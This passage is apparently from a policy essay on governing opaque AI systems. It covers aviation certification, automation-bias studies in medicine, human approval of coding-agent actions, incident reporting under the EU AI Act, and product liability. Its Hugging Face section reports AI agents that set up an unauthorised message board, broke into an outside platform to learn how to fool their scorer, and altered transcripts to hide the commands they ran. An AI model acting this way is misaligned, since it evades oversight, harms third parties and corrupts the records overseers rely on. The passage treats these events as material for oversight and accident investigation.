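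The repairs made the aircraft depend less on its pilots. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts once for each high-angle event, and stops before the stabiliser has moved so far that the crew lose control. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. The review had found an extremely unlikely failure in the flight computers that did need a quick response, and Boeing added a monitor to detect and stop the resulting wrong commands. Pilots got eight new or revised procedures and a standard alert for disagreeing sensors. Airlines also had to provide simulator training on MCAS failures, according to Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020).

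In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The 2024 version of section 25.1309 explicitly requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, although the NTSB recommendations it cites all predate the MAX. That requirement alone might not have stopped MCAS, because Boeing had not classified the failure as catastrophic. The classification depended on an assumption about how pilots would react, so a regulator has to check that assumption as well as the calculations based on it.

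MCAS was conventional software that engineers could trace to its requirements. They could have worked out what a false sensor reading would do and tested pilots in a simulator with every warning it would set off. Engineers often can't list a learned model's faults in advance, so they can't test how a crew would respond to them. Opacity makes an assumption about human reactions harder to test, but the 737 MAX shows that the assumption can be wrong even when engineers can trace the software.

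### Devices that work without a clinician

Some medical devices, such as the IDx-DR eye-screening system, have never depended on a clinician at the moment of use. An implanted defibrillator goes further and treats the patient without anyone's approval. It delivers a shock within seconds of detecting a deadly heart rhythm, because waiting would be fatal. A cardiologist oversees the device by setting in advance the heart rates that trigger it and reviewing its records afterwards.

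Human oversight is therefore one way to make a product safe, not a universal requirement of safety law. Article 14 comes closer to a universal requirement because it covers every high-risk system, but it requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A clinic using an eye-screening device could reasonably comply by checking a sample of results and suspending the device if the results get worse. Requiring a doctor to approve every result would remove most of the benefit for clinics without an eye specialist.

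### Who answers for the outcome

If a person and a machine share a task, somebody has to be responsible when it goes wrong. The FAA insists that AI is a tool and that its designer is responsible for how it performs. It avoids calling AI a copilot or a crew member because those terms suggest that the machine could be accountable and that its faults would resemble a human's. As automation takes over work that people used to do, the FAA says, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer.

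EASA talks of "human-AI teaming", and its 2024 paper keeps the user accountable throughout Level 2. This is awkward at Level 2B, where the user has only partial authority but remains accountable for the whole operation. For Level 3, EASA accepts that the transfer of authority will mean reconsidering accountability. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that regulators ask who remains responsible under advanced automation and whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions.

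Human oversight can create what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been watching a programme on a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

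The driver in that case was negligent, so it is not a pure example of blame without control. There is also a good argument for holding overseers responsible, since someone who will never have to answer for a mistake has less reason to look for one. But Uber had given one person the job of spending hours at a time watching a system that rarely needed help, and people are bad at that.

The FAA's principle does not fully prevent this, because it also lets the designer specify which responsibilities belong to people. A maker could print "the user must verify every output" in the manual and treat any later accident as the user's failure. Article 26 gives overseers some protection by requiring that they have authority and support, but it doesn't require anyone to show that they can do the job. A maker that names a person as its safeguard should have to test whether people can do it with the real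 system at the real pace of work. If the tests show they can't, the maker should remain responsible for the errors they miss.

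## How well people catch a model's errors

A regulator testing whether people can oversee a model needs to know what share of its errors they catch and what share of its correct answers they wrongly overrule. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases and a person reviews every answer. A reviewer who catches and corrects 90% of the errors leaves errors in 0.2% of cases, while one who catches and corrects only 30% leaves them in 1.4%.

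Wrongly overruling correct answers can easily cancel this benefit, because 98% of the answers are correct to begin with:

| Errors caught | Correct answers overruled | Errors left | Errors added | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | None | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 90% | None | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.98% | 1.18% |
| 30% | None | 1.4% | 0% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 1% | 1.4% | 0.98% | 2.38% |

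The reviewer in the last row does more harm than good. If the model errs at rate *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and overrules a share *f* of the correct answers, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces errors only if *f*, the share of correct answers the reviewer overrules, is below *ce*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the model's error rate and *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. If the model errs in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches 90% of those errors, the reviewer must overrule fewer than about 1.8% of correct answers for review to help. If the model's error rate falls to 0.2%, that limit falls to about 0.18%.

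The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often they aren't. Wrongly overruling a model's "no fracture" finding may only mean a second X-ray for the patient. Still, such mistakes are common enough to matter. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people relied on AI too little more often than too much.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, and showed them grades that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten grades were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

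Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did best, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still missed more than half of the errors.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, no patient depended on the readings, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. Real conditions might not give better results, though. Radiologists may take more care with real patients, but they may also be less suspicious of a system that is rarely wrong.

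Experience seems to help people catch a model's errors more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that didn't exist, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The very experienced readers' share stayed at 63%, though each figure comes from only 30 readings.

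An AI system can also mislead people by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, who examined 60 sets of breast images. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

### Physicians given flawed advice

Physicians also find a language model's fluent advice hard to resist. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial first released in 2025, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

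All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course didn't solve the problem, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied physicians who could check the model's sources. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, answered 16 questions each. They could change each answer after seeing one from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

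In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the result raises doubts about the American exemption for decision-support software, which relies on clinicians being able to check the basis of a recommendation. These physicians did check, and they often gave up the right answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

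Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, a version of GPT customised for working with clinicians raised their scores by 9.9 percentage points when they saw the AI's opinion first and by 6.8 when they saw it second. Even so, *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

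### Loss of skill

An overseer who relies on a system for long enough may get worse at the task, and so at noticing the system's mistakes. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres, which had introduced AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

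Nineteen experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. For example, the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction may have been at lower risk. HMP Global Learning Network reports that exposure to AI was still associated with fewer detections after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They couldn't adjust for every difference between the groups, though, and three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts.

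If the effect is real, a hospital can't assume its endoscopists remain an adequate fallback when the system fails. This wouldn't make the AI harmful overall, since similar technology raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial of 685 patients.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work safely together comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

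The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

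| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Larger interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The interval-cancer result is the most important for safety, because it counts the cancers everyone missed. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below 20% more, so the trial only just met its goal. The trial tested one system in one country, and it did not measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm. England is starting a larger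 trial that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

MASAI's readers and Dratsch's radiologists were all trained and had a well-defined task, so those factors alone don't explain MASAI's success. The Swedish programme also used a real system with a realistic error rate, had two people read the riskiest images, and followed the women for two years to see what it had missed.

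MASAI also does not show that its radiologists were good at catching the AI's errors. Suppose Dratsch's very experienced readers used a system that was wrong in 2% of cases. They would choose the correct grade 81.6% of the time, compared with 82.3% if the system were never wrong. A trial that measured only overall accuracy would find little difference, even though the readers missed more than half of the system's errors. MASAI is evidence that the whole arrangement works, which is probably what matters most for screening, but it would be a poor reason to rely on the same radiologists to catch the errors of a system that had started to fail.

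### When a person and an AI beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are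 good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure deserves some caution, because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

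This complicates the case for a general duty of human oversight, because supervision may make results worse on average as models outperform the people who supervise them. But an overseer who spoils a few good answers may still be worth having if they prevent one disaster, and we can't tell from these pooled averages how often that happens.

### What helps people catch errors

Explanations have a mixed record. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its answers, but this was an exploratory result about general performance, not errors specifically. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove this effect. According to *Human-AI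 Complementarity* (2025), contrastive explanations, which typically set out the case for competing answers, make people rely less on both wrong and right advice. They therefore raise both *c* and *f* in the formula above.

Confidence signals may work better if they come from a source other than the model that gave the answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. Some also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families, so it was closer to a second opinion than to a model's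 rating of its own answer.

Half of the recommendations in that trial were wrong, so doubting them was often right. With a model that errs in 2% of cases, the same warnings could lead physicians to overrule too many correct answers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. But Chanda's physicians answered first and still gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. It may be safer not to show the model's answer at all. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's answers did much better when the model was right and no better when it was wrong. People who worked on separate parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern.

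Planting errors is a promising idea, but there is little direct evidence for it. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and supervisors record how many the screeners find. Planting errors should help because it makes errors less rare, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. We don't yet know whether planted errors would make a radiologist better at catching a model's real ones.

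### People supervising software agents

Software agents often ask a person to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the actions are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work.

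Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing approval requests with its checker, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. But the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The checker let 116 of the commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those, so a person reviewing commands after the checker would have caught about one error in 20.

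People do better when they have fewer and clearer decisions to make. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

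For another group, a model approved some routine actions and passed the rest to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants still approved 46% of those. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, blocking only about 40% of the actions that went too far. They had mostly set their rules to "ask me", and usually said yes when asked. Some of the approved actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so these rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. All three groups felt similarly in control, which suggests that a regulator shouldn't rely on asking overseers how well they are doing.

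Outside experiments, many users have stopped reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of these the agent had acted under automatic approval. Users also cannot judge some approval requests, because the requests show a command but not what it will do to the files.

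Interviews and usage data suggest that people keep some oversight of agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners also set limits in advance or check the finished work, and warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. This may be a sensible way for them to divide their attention, but interrupting an agent can't recover data after it has deleted the only copy.

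### Measuring the person and the system together

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and finds that they mostly rely on people to do something that, according to the evidence, people can't do reliably. Green argues that these policies also give faulty algorithms false legitimacy. He would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

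A product regulator could turn this into a test by requiring the maker to measure how many of the model's errors people catch, how many correct outputs they overrule, and the final error rate with and without human review. Naming a supervisor would not be enough. The test conditions would have to be realistic, as in usability tests for medical devices, and the regulator would set the pass mark according to the harm an error could do. For some image-reading aids, the FDA already expects studies in which radiologists read the same cases with and without the device. Those studies mostly measure overall accuracy, so the main change would be to report accuracy separately for the cases the model gets wrong.

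The maker could produce these figures without explaining the model, but the practical objections are serious.

A good model makes few errors, so measuring how often people catch them takes many cases. With a 2% error rate, it takes about 5,000 cases to collect 100 errors, and with 100 errors a catch rate of 90% can be measured only to within about six percentage points. The maker can plant errors to save time, but too many make the participants unusually alert. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the model's own, especially when the model makes a kind of error nobody anticipated. A reasonable compromise is to mix real errors from earlier testing into ordinary work at a low rate. In a hospital, someone would have to remove the planted cases before they could affect a patient.

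The share of a model's errors that people catch also varies. It differed more than twofold between Dratsch's least and most experienced readers, and fell by more than two-thirds during the sessions in Anthropic's experiment. It could also change when the maker updates the model or the overseers lose practice. One measurement before approval therefore isn't enough, and hospitals would have to repeat it. Small clinics see too few errors to do this alone, but the maker could pool results from many clinics.

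Some errors take years to confirm, as in the MASAI trial, which needed two years of follow-up to count missed cancers. Experts also disagree about what counts as an error in much open-ended advice. A regulator could still test whether people catch clear-cut mistakes, such as a dangerous dose or a missed heart attack, and leave matters of judgment out of the score.

Makers may object most that the test could show that a person doesn't lower the final error rate. The maker then couldn't count that person as a safeguard, and would have to show that the model is safe enough alone or limit what it can do. Going by Anthropic's figures, a developer who approves an agent's commands one at a time already wouldn't count as a safeguard.

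## Operating records, incident reports and accident investigation

If nobody catches a model's mistake in time, the maker and the regulator still have to find out why it happened and prevent it from happening again. Aviation is unusually good at this, which is a large part of why flying is so safe.

### How aviation learns from accidents

An airliner carries two crash-protected recorders. One stores flight data such as altitude, speed and control positions, and the other stores cockpit sound. In the United States, the NTSB examines both after an accident. It has been independent of the FAA's parent department since 1975, because a regulator that approved a design may be partly to blame for a crash. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

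Accidents are too rare for investigators to learn everything from them, so the FAA also funds a confidential reporting scheme, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who break a rule by mistake and report it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA removes their names before it shares the report.

The NTSB can only recommend repairs, but the FAA can require them through an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect, modify or ground an aircraft.

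The Boeing 737's rudder problem shows how operating records, incident reports and accident investigation work together. In 1991 a United Airlines 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, and the NTSB could not find the cause. A USAir 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh in 1994. Neither aircraft recorded the position of its rudder, so investigators inferred it from the aircraft's movements. In 1996 a third crew lost control for a few seconds but landed safely and could describe what happened. Tests then showed that a jammed valve could move the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command. The FAA required airliners to record many more measurements, and in 2002 it ordered a redesign of the rudder system.

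Accident investigation assumes that an investigator can use the record to find a cause and then identify a repair that removes it. With a learned model, an investigator can partly identify the cause, but it is much harder to be confident that a repair will remove it.

### Reporting duties for medical devices and AI systems

American medical device makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. They have five working days if the public needs urgent protection. EU rules allow 15 days for most serious incidents, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health.

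Article 73 of the AI Act uses the same three periods. According to European Commission's *Article 73*, they run from when the maker, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident involving a high-risk AI system | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

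Makers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because the device rules already cover injuries.

The maker has to report an incident as soon as a causal link to the system is reasonably likely, and the first report may be incomplete. The duty to report therefore carries over to AI unchanged, because the maker doesn't need to explain the model to meet it. The maker then has to investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings. This protects the evidence, as guarding the wreckage does after a crash, but a software maker can also save an exact copy of the system.

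The authorities can order a correction, withdrawal or recall. Under Article 82, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they can demand action when a high-risk system presents a risk even though it complies with the Act. Corrective orders can therefore work for opaque models too, just as regulators could ground the 737 MAX before investigators had finished.

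Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires makers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The 2026 amendments dropped the requirement to base the monitoring plan on a Commission template, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it mostly states what the logs are for. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is much too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

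The 2026 law postponed the logging requirement in Article 12 to December 2027 or August 2028, but Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting, as applying since 2 August 2026. The practical effect is unclear because the amended Article 113, quoted in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also postpones most of the rules that define a high-risk system. If the reporting duty already applies, some makers must report incidents two years before they have to keep the logs needed to investigate them.

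### From a misread scan to an attempted repair

Suppose the wrist X-ray product clears a patient who turns out to have a fracture. With invented figures, the investigation might go like this:

1. The log identifies the images and the model version. It shows a score of 0.31, below the 0.5 needed to flag a fracture, and shows that the doctor accepted the result after six seconds.
2. The maker runs the same images through a saved copy of that version and gets 0.31 again. This makes a corrupted file or a display fault unlikely.
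3. An engineer covers parts of the image one at a time. Covering a small metal marker beside the wrist raises the score to 0.68, while the other changes make little difference.
4. The training data contain 3,000 images with this type of marker, and only 4% of them show a fracture, compared with 30% of all the images. Most came from a clinic that checks healed wrists.
5. The maker adds 500 images of fractures with the marker and retrains the model, which now gives the patient's scan a score of 0.81.

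The investigation has found a plausible cause without anyone reading the model's parameters. The maker can rerun the model with one thing changed, which an air-crash investigator can't do with a crash, so in this respect the maker has better evidence. To test the explanation further, the maker could add the marker to images of other fractures and see whether the old model starts to miss them.

The repair is less convincing. The old model found 276 of the 300 fractures in the maker's test set, and the new one finds 277. The new model finds nine fractures that the old model missed, but misses eight that it found. If five of those eight are in patients over 75, and none of the nine are, the new model finds 29 of the 40 fractures in that group, down from 34. It would still meet the 92% pass mark in the maker's change control plan.

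Nobody can say why those eight results changed, because retraining can alter every parameter. Some might have changed even without the new images, since training usually starts from random parameter values. Engineers also have to test a new rudder valve, but they know which parts it affects.

Engineers may be able to make a better repair outside the model. Ordinary software could blank out everything except the wrist before the model receives the image, and engineers could verify that software in the usual way. They would still have to retest the model on the altered images. This repair works only if the cause of the error is separate from the thing the model has to recognise, so it would not help a model that misses a crack because the crack is faint.

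The maker should therefore compare the two versions case by case and rerun every failure that users have reported. Even then, the maker can show only that the new version passes those cases, so meeting the duty to correct faults requires a new kind of evidence and gives less assurance than it does for a valve.

### What reports on AI medical devices show

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in the FDA's adverse-event database to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for 594 of the reports. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, and the two products' makers may report more diligently than others, so these counts don't show that the products are unsafe.

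The makers classed 857 of the events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. According to both death reports, the device was not to blame. In one injury report, a heart-scan analysis had wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain, but the company traced the error to a human analyst. According to other reports, users were at fault, including one who had used expired test strips.

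Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date, compared with about 22% for medical devices generally. The reports seldom contain enough information to show whether the learned model was at fault, so they can't support a reliable count of the harm that models cause. A smaller study of 266 reports by David Lyell and colleagues (2023) found that problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of them. Mistakes in using the device accounted for only 7% but were about four times as likely to cause harm.

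Incident reports can miss many of the models' errors. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors may ignore a tool they find unhelpful rather than report it. Many errors also don't look like malfunctions. If a device estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease and the patient is healthy, the device may still be working correctly. Checking its percentages requires results from many patients, but each incident report covers a single case.

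The IDx-DR eye-screening system missed about one in eight patients with the disease in its trial, so a single miss in a clinic is expected, but a rise to one in four would be alarming. Incident reports suit failures that should almost never happen. Regulators also need monitoring like that in Article 72 of the EU AI Act to notice when a tolerated error becomes more common.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

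In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company.

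They had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A broader set later led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

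The records were good enough to establish a likely motive. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They also believed, wrongly, that the scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating. The agents' written reasoning might not reveal their actual motives, but their messages and joint projects suggest the same motive.

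Several things stayed uncertain:

- **Training:** the investigation's agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, but nobody tested this explanation.
- **The main model:** OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype behind about 95% of the agents. The investigators couldn't run it again to see, for example, whether it would behave differently with solvable tasks.
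- **The records:** some agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. Over 7% of the transcripts contained such entries. Those the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden tampering.
- **The analysis:** there was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the other agents in the attack. Its summaries were sometimes too charitable to the agents.

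An earlier repair had already failed to stop agents from communicating. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed a security weakness and replaced the affected server, but by 8 July agents in a new round of tests were communicating again. The repair had closed one route without removing the agents' tendency to look for another. Replacing the server also destroyed evidence by erasing the messages on an earlier board, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

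Article 73 would not have required a report on the prototype, because it covers high-risk systems on the EU market. The investigators also had much less power and independence than the NTSB has in an air-crash inquiry, where it can subpoena records and decide what to investigate and publish. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their judgment calls. An agency with legal powers would have less reason to consider this.

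### What a recorder for AI systems should keep

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In aviation, EASA treats recording as part of explainability and wants applicants to record the operating data needed to explain afterwards how an AI system behaved and interacted with its user.

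For a learned model, that should include:

- the exact input, and any random numbers used to choose the output
- the version of the model, its settings and its instructions, with a working copy in storage
- the output, including any score or confidence rating
- what the user saw and did, and when
- for agents, every action and every message to another agent, with the time

A separate system should write the log to a place that the agents can't alter.

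Storing the exact images a vision model receives during landing can take a lot of space. A high-definition camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 56 gigabytes of uncompressed video in a five-minute approach. Lossy compression would save space, but it changes the pixels, so the model might respond differently when an investigator replays the landing. An aircraft could reasonably keep exact images for the last few minutes and compressed ones for the rest of the flight.

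The privacy objection is stronger for some products than for others. A hospital already stores its X-rays, so the wrist product's log needs only a reference to the image and a way to check that nobody has changed it. A medical chatbot's log may contain things that patients have told nobody else, and keeping it for years puts them at risk of a serious breach. A maker could delete most conversations early and keep those that led to a complaint, but it would then be unable to explain some errors discovered later.

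Aviation has the same conflict over cockpit voice recordings. American law protects pilots by barring the NTSB from publishing the recordings, though it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Keeping only a short recording also protects privacy, but evidence can be lost. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the recorder held only two hours of sound and overwrote the event before anyone saved it. Congress has since required 25-hour recorders. Where the possible harm is this serious, restricting who can use a recording seems a better way to protect privacy than keeping the recording short.

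Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential business information and to request only strictly necessary data. OpenAI gave its investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. A company can therefore share its records with investigators and protect its secrets by limiting what they publish.

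## Defect, proof and disclosure in product liability

The records that help an investigator find a cause can also determine whether an injured person gets compensation. Product liability mostly doesn't depend on whether the maker was careless. In 1944, after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a Californian waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor argued that the manufacturer should pay even if nobody could prove negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* summarises his reasoning that manufacturers can guard against hazards the public can't and are best placed to insure against them. California adopted this rule in 1963, and most other states followed.

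Strict liability of this kind looks well suited to opaque models, because a maker can't excuse itself by saying it didn't understand its own product. But the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

Suppose a hospital buys a machine-learning model that reads each patient's pulse, breathing rate and blood tests every hour and alerts a nurse if its risk score passes 0.6. One night a patient develops sepsis after an operation, but the score never rises above 0.35. The nurse is uneasy about the patient's breathing but sees no alert and waits until morning, and the patient dies. The maker reruns the model on the patient's record, gets the same scores and can't explain why they were so low.

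### Three kinds of defect

American product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary. Most states recognise three kinds of defect:

- a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a flaw in the glass
- a design defect, where every item is too dangerous because of how the maker designed it
- a warning defect, where the maker fails to give adequate instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks

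Software rarely has manufacturing defects, because every copy is the same. A corrupted file on the hospital's computer would count, but the rerun makes corruption unlikely. The family could argue that every missed patient departs from the intended design, since the maker intended the software to catch them all. That argument would make every error a defect, and a court would probably answer that the maker shipped exactly the parameters it meant to ship. The family therefore has to argue that the design or the warnings were defective.

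### Two tests for a defective design

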